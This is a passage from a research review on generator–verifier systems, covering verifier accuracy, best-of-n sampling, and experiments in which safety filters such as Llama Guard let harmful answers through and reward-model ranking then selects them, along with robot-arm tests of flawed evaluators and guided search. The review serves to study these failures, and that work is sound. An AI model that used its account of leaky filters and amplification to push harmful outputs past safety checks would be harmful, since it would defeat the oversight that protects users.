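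Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for returning a wrong program. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost c points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. Returning a passing program is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4 and 89% for c = 8. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. For high enough penalties, the best number was zero.

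There is a best number of attempts because tasks differ in difficulty, even though the tenth attempt at any one task is exactly as good as the first. The system solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. This effect was much stronger for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why.

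*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later found a similar problem in maths. It compared automatic marking, which checks the final answer, with marking by hand, which also catches bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. The gap between the two persisted however many samples the system drew, and the problem was worse on harder benchmarks, so an answer key is also a proxy, though usually a good one.

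### Fifteen models in both roles

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison. It used 14 open models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, each as both a generator and a verifier. The test set contained 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 general knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Every model wrote 64 answers to every problem. Every verifier then judged a sample of eight answers from each generator, half of them correct where possible, by writing out its reasoning and then giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

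Zhou and colleagues measured how often verifiers accepted right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones. The two rates responded to different things:

| Change | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | Steady rise | No clear trend |
| Stronger generator | Slight rise | Large fall |

In all three subjects, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern persisted when Zhou and colleagues used verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict.

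To find out why, Zhou and colleagues had another language model inspect almost 99,000 wrong answers for obvious defects, such as self-contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing conclusions. Stronger generators made fewer of these defects. In the cases the researchers read themselves, a strong generator typically made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so the result looked like a good solution.

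The effect of difficulty has a different cause. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Suppose a verifier did only this. If it solved the problem correctly with probability a and, when both it and the generator were wrong, gave the same wrong answer with probability s, it would accept right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate (1 − a)s. It would therefore accept right answers more often on easy problems, where a is higher, as Zhou and colleagues observed. In 39% of the wrongful rejections they examined on the hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

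This strategy can be less accurate than tossing a coin. If a question has three options and the verifier always gets it wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. Its accuracy is 0% on right answers and 50% on wrong ones, which averages to 25%. Zhou and colleagues found verifiers with accuracy below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

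Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. The verifier comparing those answers with its own can't easily explain this, because it would have had to make the same mistakes on at least 83% of those problems. More likely, it accepted wrong solutions because they were coherent.

### Where a better verifier helps

Models that solve problems well also tend to verify well, but the relationship depends on difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, verification accuracy leveled off at around 65%. On easy problems, some verifiers that could solve nearly everything still differed by about ten percentage points in how well they judged other models' solutions.

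Zhou and colleagues also compared a strong verifier, GPT-4o, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B, by how much each raised the share of correct answers among those it accepted. The two performed similarly on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong, mainly because neither helped much. The gains in these cases were at most about ten percentage points for either verifier.

Verification helped most when the generator was fairly weak, because its mistakes were easy to spot and it still produced enough right answers to keep. On one set of maths problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the 9-billion-parameter version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

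That figure is the paper's most striking and least typical result. It comes from 181 problems in one difficulty band, which the average model solves 70% to 80% of the time. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

### Why neither component has a grade of its own

In the Gemma example, replacing the smaller generator with the larger one adds 10.3 points without a verifier and 2.5 points with one. Equivalently, adding the verifier helps the smaller generator by 7.8 points more than the larger one. Because the two components interact, collecting more data would not give a single number for each component's effect. In a swap test, the generator would appear four times as important without the GPT-4o verifier as with it.

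A stronger generator can make the filtered system less accurate if its errors are harder to detect. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts 32% of a weak generator's errors and 83% of a strong generator's, in line with the rejection rates for Qwen2.5-72B. If the weak generator is right 40% of the time, about 68% of its accepted answers are right. The strong generator has to be right about 63% of the time to match that. Upgrading to a strong generator that is right 60% of the time would be a large improvement in a test of the generator alone, but it would reduce the share of accepted answers that are right to about 64%.

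The result of this calculation is probably exaggerated, because Zhou and colleagues measured rejection rates only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. These problems are unusually difficult for the strongest generators.

Zhou and colleagues' result is also compatible with that of Stroebl and colleagues, who found more wrong answers among the passing programs of weak generators, because the two papers measure different fractions. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing answers that are wrong. A strong generator can be worse on the first measure and better on the second if it makes few enough errors. Iyengar's comparison of GPT-4o and Vicuna-7B fits the same pattern.

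A company that tests its verifier on last year's generator and then upgrades the generator therefore has, in effect, an untested verifier.

### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues kept the generator fixed and tried to build a better evaluator from 33 existing reward models and language-model judges. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1% correct answers, barely better than the 68.4% from taking the first answer. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, and a plain average weights the bad ones as heavily as the good ones.

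Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to accurate verifiers. The difficulty is finding out which ones are accurate without an answer key, and Weaver does this by looking at how often they agree. Suppose two verifiers are each right with probability a and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

If they agree on 68% of answers, and we assume they are better than chance, then a must be 0.8. With many verifiers of unequal quality, each pair gives equations of this kind, and Weaver estimates the accuracies that fit them best. It first converts all scores to yes-or-no votes and discards verifiers that seem uninformative. It still needs labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right.

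Given the same 100 candidates per question, Weaver chose a right answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the single reward model. This closes 78% of the gap between the reward model and a perfect verifier. Only the evaluator changed, so this is a swap test with a replacement that people can build. It shows that the evaluator was responsible for most of the avoidable errors on these questions. Weaver also made up for a weaker generator. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and small verifiers, it reached 70.0%, close to what the 70-billion-parameter generator achieved by majority vote.

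Afrin and Shihab found no benefit from elaborate weighting in their test with five judges. This may be because weights matter less when the judges are similarly good.

The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. If two verifiers were right only 60% of the time but always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every answer, so the formula would give a = 1 and the method would treat both as always right. Weaver's results suggest that errors were independent enough on these exam questions. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw the gains shrink as they added verifiers, which they attributed to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

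### Questions of fact

Some answers are easier to check than to produce, such as the solution to a Sudoku. But checking an answer about a country's capital seems to take the same knowledge as giving it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They use "gap" in a slightly different sense, for how much better a model is at verifying a fact than at stating it. Eight open models from four families all learned to verify the facts before they could state them, but the gap usually closed with enough training. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

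Changing a fact had a worse effect. After training on a new cure for the disease, the models gave the new cure when asked, but accepted both the old cure and the new one when asked to verify answers. A generator can therefore be up to date while a verifier built from the same model still approves outdated answers.

Davidson and colleagues found similar stages in commercial models by testing them on real facts with different amounts of press coverage. The models could neither state nor verify obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, but could do both for recent closing values of the S&P 500. The gap between stating and verifying was widest for facts with intermediate coverage. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

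This helps explain a conflict in earlier work. Song and colleagues found no gap between generation and verification on a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song's model had seen those facts often enough to be past the stage where a gap exists. West and colleagues even found cases where models generate better than they verify, but on other kinds of tasks.

A model can also be a harmful verifier. The smallest version of GPT 5.4 accepted 49% of true statements and rejected only 29% of false ones, averaged over the three kinds of facts. Filtering statements by its verdicts could easily raise the share that are false. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When the full-size GPT 5.4 reasoned longer, it accepted more true statements (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61% instead of 64%).

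These rates depend on which false statements the experimenters chose. Davidson and colleagues made most of theirs by altering the true number, such as by moving a basketball score by up to ten points. Models were noticeably worse at rejecting a wrong hit song if it had held the same chart position a week earlier. A generator's own mistakes may well resemble these outdated answers more than the altered numbers. The experiments also didn't include selection among a generator's candidates.

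### Errors that generator and verifier share

In the simple model of a verifier that solves the problem and compares answers, s was the chance that the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator. When one model plays both roles, s should be high. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems in logic, maths, and general and scientific knowledge. It compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in different families.

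They measure verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Shared errors reduce this gain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a generator is right 60% of the time and two verifiers each accept 95% of its right answers. The first verifier comes from another model family and accepts 30% of the wrong answers, so 83% of the answers it accepts are right and its gain is 23 percentage points. The second is the generator itself, which accepts 70% of its own wrong answers, so 67% of the answers it accepts are right and its gain is 7 points.

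Lu and colleagues found this ordering in practice. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers, so they gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did. Extra training in reasoning made the Qwen models much better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but they gained less from checking their own.

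One explanation is that models favor reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from similar generators. This evidence is suggestive, but the effect of similarity is hard to separate from that of strength. Two strong models often write similar solutions because both are right, and Zhou and colleagues showed that a strong generator's errors are harder for almost any verifier to catch.

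A second explanation is that strong models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by two older families. If a model has already looked for mistakes, checking again with the same model won't find many more, because the remaining mistakes are ones it can't detect.

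Under either explanation, it makes sense to choose a verifier from a different family than the generator, but this doesn't make their errors independent. Davidson and colleagues gave the same false statements to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, and counted how often both models accepted them.

| False statements about | Both accepted | Expected if errors were independent |
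|---|---|---|
| Stock market values | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Basketball scores | 17.2% | 7.5% |
| Lottery numbers | 40.2% | 29.1% |

Some of the excess must come from facts that are hard for every model, such as the scores of old games, rather than from a shared bias. In either case, a system that relies on one model to catch another's mistakes will miss them. The cause matters more when choosing a fix, because looking up obscure facts would help, while a shared bias may require a verifier that works differently, such as a program that runs the code.

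### Where there is no answer key

Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to any area where people can define correctness and check it reliably. People often can't define harm or can't check for it reliably, so it helps to separate the arithmetic in these results from the measurements.

The ceiling on resampling applies to any property that a filter accepts or rejects, so if a filter passes some harmful answers, drawing more samples won't remove them from the accepted share. The rule for weighing harm against benefit also applies, but with a stricter threshold. If a harmful answer is a thousand times as bad as a good answer is useful, the system should return an accepted answer only if it has at least a 99.9% chance of being safe.

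The finding that strong generators make less detectable errors is empirical and may not carry over to harmful answers. It seems to depend on strong generators making fewer visible slips. It could well apply to harm that comes from a mistake, such as a program with a subtle security hole or a fluent guide to drain cleaning with one dangerous step. It is less clear whether it applies to harm that involves no mistake. Accurate instructions for making a poison may be no harder to recognize than garbled ones, because a filter can react to the subject without checking the chemistry. A stronger generator might make such answers more dangerous without making them harder to detect.

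Measuring a filter's errors is also harder without an answer key, because a person or a model has to label the test answers. Suppose a filter passes 10 of every 100 harmful answers, and the labeling model mislabels 8 of those 10 as harmless. The test then counts 92 harmful answers, of which the filter passed 2, so the measured error rate is about 2% when the true rate is 10%. Testing more answers with the same labeling model would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 2%.

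Harmful answers may also be rare. Zhou and colleagues could fill half of each test sample with wrong answers because their generators produced many. If a generator writes something harmful once in a thousand draws, collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 draws and a reliable way to recognize them. Testers can write harmful examples themselves or take them from another model, which is much less work. But the filter may catch those examples at a very different rate from the harmful outputs of the generator they plan to use, as Qwen2.5-72B's rejection rates of 68% and 17% show.

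## Harmful outputs that pass a safety filter and are then ranked first

Wachi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about harm under best-of-n. They studied a system in which a learned safety filter removes some candidates and a reward model ranks the rest. They call it safety hacking when the system returns an unsafe output that passed the filter. If the filter rejects every candidate and the system gives no answer, that does not count.

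The problem can be divided into contamination and amplification. Contamination means that the filter accepts some unsafe outputs. Amplification means that the ranking makes those outputs more likely to be selected. Suppose 2% of accepted candidates are unsafe. A system that picks among them at random returns an unsafe output 2% of the time, because of contamination alone. If ranking raises the rate to 30%, the other 28 percentage points come from amplification.

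### How a small leak can become the usual result

Choose any score t. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe draw. If at least one unsafe candidate beats t and no safe one does, the system must return an unsafe output. Therefore

P(unsafe output) ≥ (1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

Here (1 − a)ⁿ is the chance that no accepted safe candidate beats t, and the subtraction removes the cases in which no unsafe one does either. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe candidates gives an upper limit:

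P(unsafe output) ≤ 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ + (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

Suppose t is the highest score that any accepted safe output can get, so a = 0, and that 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that pass the filter and score above t. The chance of an unsafe result is then at least 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. These figures hold even if the filter is right about almost every other output.

Wachi and colleagues illustrate amplification with a toy problem. Of all candidates, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Accepted outputs have a true reward of 0.8 if safe and 0.2 if unsafe. The reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so it usually scores an unsafe output lower but occasionally scores one much too high.

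At n = 1, 2.3% of the returned outputs were unsafe, close to the expected one in 40. At n = 8,192, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. With that many draws, about 3,200 safe candidates pass the filter, and the best of them scores around 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe candidates pass, but the best of those scores around 2.6. With t = 1.7, the lower bound on the probability of an unsafe result is similar, at 98%.

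Changing the toy problem shows what drives the effect.

| Version of the toy problem | Unsafe results at n = 8,192 |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.96% |
| Noise of 0.6 for unsafe outputs | 69.7% |
| Noise of 0.2 for both kinds | 0% |
| Filter that passes no unsafe outputs | 0% |
| Random pick among accepted outputs | about 2.5% |

With equal noise, the unsafe results had already disappeared by n = 32. In that version, drawing more candidates made the system safer, even though the filter leaked as much as before.

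### 714 harmful requests

The language-model experiment used harmful requests from three public test sets, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. Wachi and colleagues kept 714 prompts for testing and 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, generated 256 answers to each prompt. The filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which passed answers that it gave a safety score of at least 0.95. A reward model called Beaver ranked the answers that passed.

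The team counted a selection as harmful if Llama Guard passed the answer, Beaver ranked it first and a separate classifier from HarmBench flagged it as harmful. For smaller values of n, the team shuffled each set of answers 100 times and used the first n each time. The rates leave out cases where the filter rejected every answer.

When the system selects a harmful answer, either every answer that passed the filter was harmful, so no ranking could have selected a safe one, or at least one safe answer also passed but a harmful one scored higher. The table shows how often each happened with Beaver and with a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

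| Setting | No safe answer passed | Harmful answer outranked safe ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, either reward model | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| n = 256, Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| n = 256, Skywork | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

The totals at n = 256 are slightly off because of rounding. More draws made it much less likely that only harmful answers passed the filter, but under Beaver that improvement was smaller than the increase in harmful answers ranked above safe ones. GPT-5-mini also rated the selected answers for safety and usefulness combined, and its ratings got worse as n grew, while Beaver's scores rose.

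### The same candidates under another reward model

For the Skywork row, Wachi and colleagues replaced only the reward model, keeping the same answers, filter decisions and harm labels. Drawing 256 candidates instead of one made harmful selections more common with Beaver but less common with Skywork. The difference at n = 256 is about 47 of the 714 prompts, and it must come from the ranking because nothing else changed.

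But the 9.1% was there before any ranking took place. With a single draw, the reward model has nothing to choose between, so this harm comes from the generator and the filter. How much blame Beaver deserves for the 13.4% therefore depends on what replaces it:

| Replacement for Beaver at n = 256 | Harmful selections | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| A single draw, with no ranking | 9.1% | 32% |
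| Skywork | 6.8% | 49% |
| A ranker that always prefers safe answers | 1.6% | 88% |

Skywork is a real model that anyone can install, which makes 49% the most useful of these figures for someone running such a system.

The experiment can't show how much of the 9.1% is due to the generator and how much to the filter. It determines only the product in the odds rule, which is the generator's odds of harm times the filter's acceptance ratio, or about 0.1. The 9.1% could come from a generator that writes harmful answers 20% of the time and a mediocre filter that accepts them 40% as often as safe ones. It could also come from a generator that writes harmful answers 10% of the time and a nearly useless filter that accepts them 90% as often as safe ones.

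Wachi and colleagues also tried Google's ShieldGemma as the filter, with a threshold that passed about the same share of calibration answers as Llama Guard. With Beaver as the ranker, the share of selected answers that were harmful rose from 12.1% at n = 1 to 14.8% at n = 256. The rate at n = 1 differed by three percentage points from the rate with Llama Guard, and the increase with n was smaller. The team treats the ShieldGemma test only as a check on the main result.

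The ShieldGemma data also show how much influence the ranker had. At n = 256, Beaver put a harmful answer first in 35% of the cases where both safe and harmful answers had passed. These mixed cases must have made up about 39% of all cases, so the rate of harmful answers could have ranged from 1% with the best possible ranker to about 40% with the worst.

The published rates probably understate how much harm increased with n. With ShieldGemma, the system gave no answer 14.2% of the time at n = 1 but only 1.3% at n = 256, because with more draws, at least one was more likely to pass the filter. If those non-answers count as harmless, harmful answers rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6% of all cases. For the same reason, the improvement under Skywork is probably smaller than it looks.

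### Was Beaver wrong?

The Beaver reward model may have been working as its designers intended when it ranked harmful answers first. It comes from Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Wachi and colleagues used the reward model without the cost model and left safety to the filter.

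Detailed instructions for a crime may well deserve a higher score than a refusal if helpfulness is the only standard. If that explains Beaver's rankings, the fault lies partly in the decision to rank by helpfulness after a filter that lets some harmful answers through. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they do show that a larger share of the harmful answers than of the safe ones scored at the top of Beaver's range, and that Skywork had the opposite pattern.

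The result has other limits. The team used only one generator, so the experiment can't show how much a safer one would have helped. All the prompts asked for something harmful, and the rates for ordinary requests are presumably much lower. The generator also wrote its answers independently, without feedback from the filter or the ranker.

The reliance on one classifier to define harm is a more serious concern, because another experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Chittepu and colleagues ranked candidates by

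helpfulness − λ × cost,

where a larger λ puts more weight on safety. According to two Beaver models that they used as judges, best-of-n without the penalty (λ = 0) gave very harmful answers, and the penalty helped a great deal. GPT-4o-mini, judging answers to the same prompts, saw almost no difference.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and safety as one quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver judges. This explanation is plausible, but the team trained its own reward and cost models on data from the project that also produced the Beaver judges, so those judges may make the same errors as the selecting models. A similar overlap could distort any experiment in which learned models both select the answers and grade them.

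### Limiting amplification

If ranking makes harmful outputs that pass the filter more likely to be selected, one remedy is to rank less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues test constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies the pessimism method of Huang and colleagues to the candidates that pass the filter. This method caps how much any candidate's chance of being selected can rise.

Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted outputs. Let C measure how far selection departs from a random draw among accepted outputs, with C = 1 for no departure. Wachi and colleagues prove that

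|P(unsafe output) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ(1 − κ)).

If κ = 1% and C = 2, the system returns an unsafe output at most about 11% of the time, however many candidates it draws. Ordinary best-of-n has no such limit, because its C grows to roughly half the number of accepted candidates.

This kind of limit, called coverage control, can't remove contamination. Even at C = 1, where the ranking has no effect, the system returns unsafe outputs at rate κ, which only a better filter or a safer generator can lower.

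In the toy problem, constrained pessimistic sampling kept the rate of unsafe results between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n. With a much weaker limit on concentration, the rate at n = 8,192 rose to 15.2%, compared with 99.96% for ordinary best-of-n.

The bound also limits how much a good ranker can improve safety. With Skywork at n = 256, constrained pessimistic sampling returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. Choosing this method therefore assumes that the ranker's highest scores are untrustworthy, which was true for Beaver but not for Skywork.

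### When more sampling makes answers safer

Skywork is not the only case in which selection reduced harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, combined safety training with a search over answers. They built safety into the score itself. Let H be an answer's helpfulness and S its safety, both between −1 and 1, with S above zero for safe answers. The score is

R = S × H + 2S.

Every safe answer scores above zero and every unsafe one below. Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers the score of an unsafe one. Complete instructions for making a poison (H = 1, S = −1) score −3, while an unhelpful but safe refusal (H = −0.5, S = 1) scores 1.5. A ranker that followed this rule accurately would never rank the poison instructions first if a refusal was available.

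Zhang and colleagues used such scores to train both the generator and a process reward model. They measured safety on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, using two attacks that disguise the request. On a scale where 1 is best, training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.41 to 0.88. Selecting among its answers with the process reward model added about 0.06, with either best-of-n or beam search.

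The gains from training the generator and from selection don't fairly show how much each mattered. Training gained far more, but selection came last, when only 0.12 of possible improvement remained, and it achieved about half of that. Zhang and colleagues didn't report what the same evaluator would have done for the untrained generator. The evaluator also depended on the generator, since the trained generator's ratings supplied the scores and its network became the basis of the process reward model.

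*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested selection without retraining the generator. The attacker writes the first few words of a harmful answer, and the generator has to continue it. Without a defense, the attack worked on Llama 3 8B 89.7% of the time on one set of prompts and 66.0% on another. When a small version of Llama Guard chose among several continuations, the rates fell to 58.2% and 28.5%.

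The generator stayed the same, so the improvement came from selection. The evaluator had to find continuations that moved away from a harmful opening, and the generator wrote enough of them for this to help. However, the continuations were at most 32 tokens long, or roughly two sentences, so the test can't show whether an answer that began with a refusal would have become harmful later.

A ranker that favors safe answers can still choose only from those the generator produces. In one test, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 answers per prompt from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and increased the weight on safety. A lower cost score means a safer answer.

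| Weight on safety (λ) | Average cost of selected answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.50 |
| 0.6 | −4.13 |
| 17.4 | −4.52 |

No weight could reach a target of −5, because the 20 candidates rarely included answers that safe. Reaching it would take more draws or a different generator. These costs are also the cost model's estimates, so the true limit could be worse. Chittepu and colleagues also acknowledge that an average can hide rare but severe failures.

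*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe answers for best-of-ten with a safety penalty, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. That comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of the generator, because the system also used its own safety-trained generator.

### Robots with known errors

A simulator can determine whether an action is unsafe without a classifier. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to study a robot arm. The generator was a model that turned camera images and instructions into short sequences of movements. The evaluator simulated each candidate sequence and scored it for safety and progress on the task. The researchers then added errors to the evaluator's simulation, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimeters or making the arm respond too strongly.

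The robot performed 60 tasks, ten times each. A violation meant breaking at least one safety rule, for example by touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

| Setting | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| 75 candidates, flawed evaluators | 9.1% | 47.0% |
| 75 candidates, accurate evaluator | 4.5% | 49.8% |

With the same generator, replacing the flawed evaluators with the accurate one removed about half of the violations at n = 75. Some of the remaining 4.5% may come from the scoring rule, because progress on the task could outweigh a predicted violation. The evaluator also looked only five steps ahead.

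On average, the flawed evaluators still made the robot slightly safer than a single draw did. The harm from extra sampling appeared in particular groups of tasks. In one group that involved human hands, raising n from 30 to 75 increased the violation rate from 10% to 18%. In a repeat with more runs, the rate rose from 13% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results, so the increase shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

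They also tested a filter followed by a ranker on saved decisions in which the evaluator had misplaced the objects. The system discarded every action with a predicted violation and chose the remaining action with the most predicted progress. Unsafe choices rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. This increase may not all be amplification, because the count at n = 5 left out 268 decisions in which the filter had rejected every candidate. Some of the 66 extra unsafe choices may come from difficult situations in which the system had previously done nothing.

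*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports a similar result for text quality rather than harm. On 1,000 prompts based on film reviews, the average true reward improved as n rose from 1 to 32, but the number of unacceptable answers that the evaluator rated as good also rose, from 104 to 210.

Softer selection reduced the robot's violations for all three types of evaluator error. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress was less reliable. When the evaluator misplaced objects, the best fit to the saved data set the safety weight to zero. Violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%, although the share of tasks completed safely also rose slightly. The weights had been fitted to maximize a combined reward, which traded some safety for progress.

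### Changing the generator

None of these experiments compares harmful outputs from different generators while keeping the filter and ranker fixed. Some evidence about generators comes from sampling without any selection. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it wrote its single most likely response. When it wrote 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

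That 74% is the failure rate of a system that draws 10,000 candidates and has the worst possible evaluator. It may be too high, because a classifier decided which answers were harmful. If the classifier wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the generator never wrote anything harmful.

The ranking of the generators by harmfulness also changed with the number of samples. A Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples. A company that compares generators on single answers could therefore choose the more dangerous one for a system that draws thousands of answers.

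Separating the contributions of generator, filter and ranker would take an experiment that combines several of each and counts harmful outputs for every combination. Zhou and colleagues did something like this for wrong answers, but there seems to be no equivalent for harm. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) comes close, testing several selection methods on two generators, one with safety training and one without, but it uses only one reward model and one cost model.

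There is more evidence about how much harm a better evaluator can prevent than about how much a better generator could, perhaps partly because evaluators take much less work to replace. To replace Beaver as the evaluator, Wachi and colleagues only had to rescore answers they already had. A new generator would have required another 228,608 answers and a harm label for each one that passed the filter.

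## Search guided step by step, where scores shape what is proposed

In best-of-n, the generator finishes writing before the evaluator starts, so Wachi and colleagues could replace Beaver with Skywork by rescoring saved answers. Beam search and tree search don't allow this, because the scores decide which unfinished answers the generator continues, and a different evaluator would have led to different text. From the second step on, every candidate depends on both the generator and the evaluator.

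### One round of beam search

Suppose a generator is asked for the original price of an item that now costs $96, after a shop raised the price by 20% and then cut the new price by 20%. The correct answer is $100. The generator writes four possible first steps, and the system keeps the two with the highest scores. Each score is meant to estimate the chance that the generator will reach the correct answer from that step. All the numbers are invented.

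| First step | True chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: Call the original price x, so it rose to 1.2x | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B: The two changes cancel out, so the price was $96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: Undo the cut by adding 20% to $96 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D: The total change is a 4% cut, so add 4% to $96 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Only A's score is wrong, but the system discards A and keeps C and D. Both add the same percentage back to reverse a percentage cut, so they succeed only if the generator later corrects the mistake.

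Suppose the generator completes C and D twice each and a perfect evaluator chooses among the four results. The chance of a right answer is 1 − 0.8² × 0.85², or about 54%. The chance would have been 99% if the system had kept A and C, and 94% if it had completed all four first steps once each, without pruning.

After the pruning, the generator finishes correctly only 17.5% of the time, but with accurate scores it would have done so 55% of the time. Someone who looked only at the final candidates would probably blame the generator. In best-of-n, the success rate p depends on the generator and the prompt, but in a guided search it also depends on the evaluator. A swap test therefore has to repeat the whole search with each new evaluator.

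### Small risks over many steps

A solution with 20 steps goes through 20 such rounds. If each round has a 5% chance of losing every viable path, the chance of keeping at least one to the end is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Raising that to 90% would require a risk of about 0.5% per round. These figures assume every problem has the same risk. If half the problems have no risk and the other half have a 10% risk per round, the average is still 5%, but the search keeps a viable path on 56% of the problems.

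These numbers fit the results of an older paper, *When is tree search useful for LLM planning*, which compared tree search with reranking on maths problems and on translating questions into database queries. Tree search was significantly better only when the evaluator was at least 90% accurate.

Step-by-step guidance also has a large advantage. Suppose a right answer requires 20 particular steps, and the generator takes each of them half the time. It then writes the whole answer about once in a million draws. A search that samples four options at each step, and always keeps the right one if it is there, succeeds 28% of the time after sampling only 80 steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that accurate step scores can exponentially reduce the amount of sampling needed, as in this example.

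The same mechanism can make unwanted outputs likely. Best-of-n raises the probability of any output by at most a factor of n, but a search with four options at each of 20 steps can raise it by a factor of up to 4²⁰, about a trillion. If a flawed evaluator guides every step, it offers little protection that the generator very rarely produces harmful outputs in single draws.

### Guided search against independent sampling

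*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares guided search with plain repeated sampling on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH500), using two generators with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. Guided search had a higher pass@k when samples were few, but its lead shrank as their number grew, and it eventually fell behind. This happened both with evaluators trained to predict the final outcome and with process reward models.

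Yu, Li and Wang attribute the failures of guided search to the evaluators, which misranked partial solutions and discarded all the valid ones. Unlike independent samples, which each start afresh, guided samples all continue from the few beginnings that survived, so extra samples may repeat the same mistake. But pass@k favors repeated sampling, because it assumes a perfect evaluator makes the final choice.

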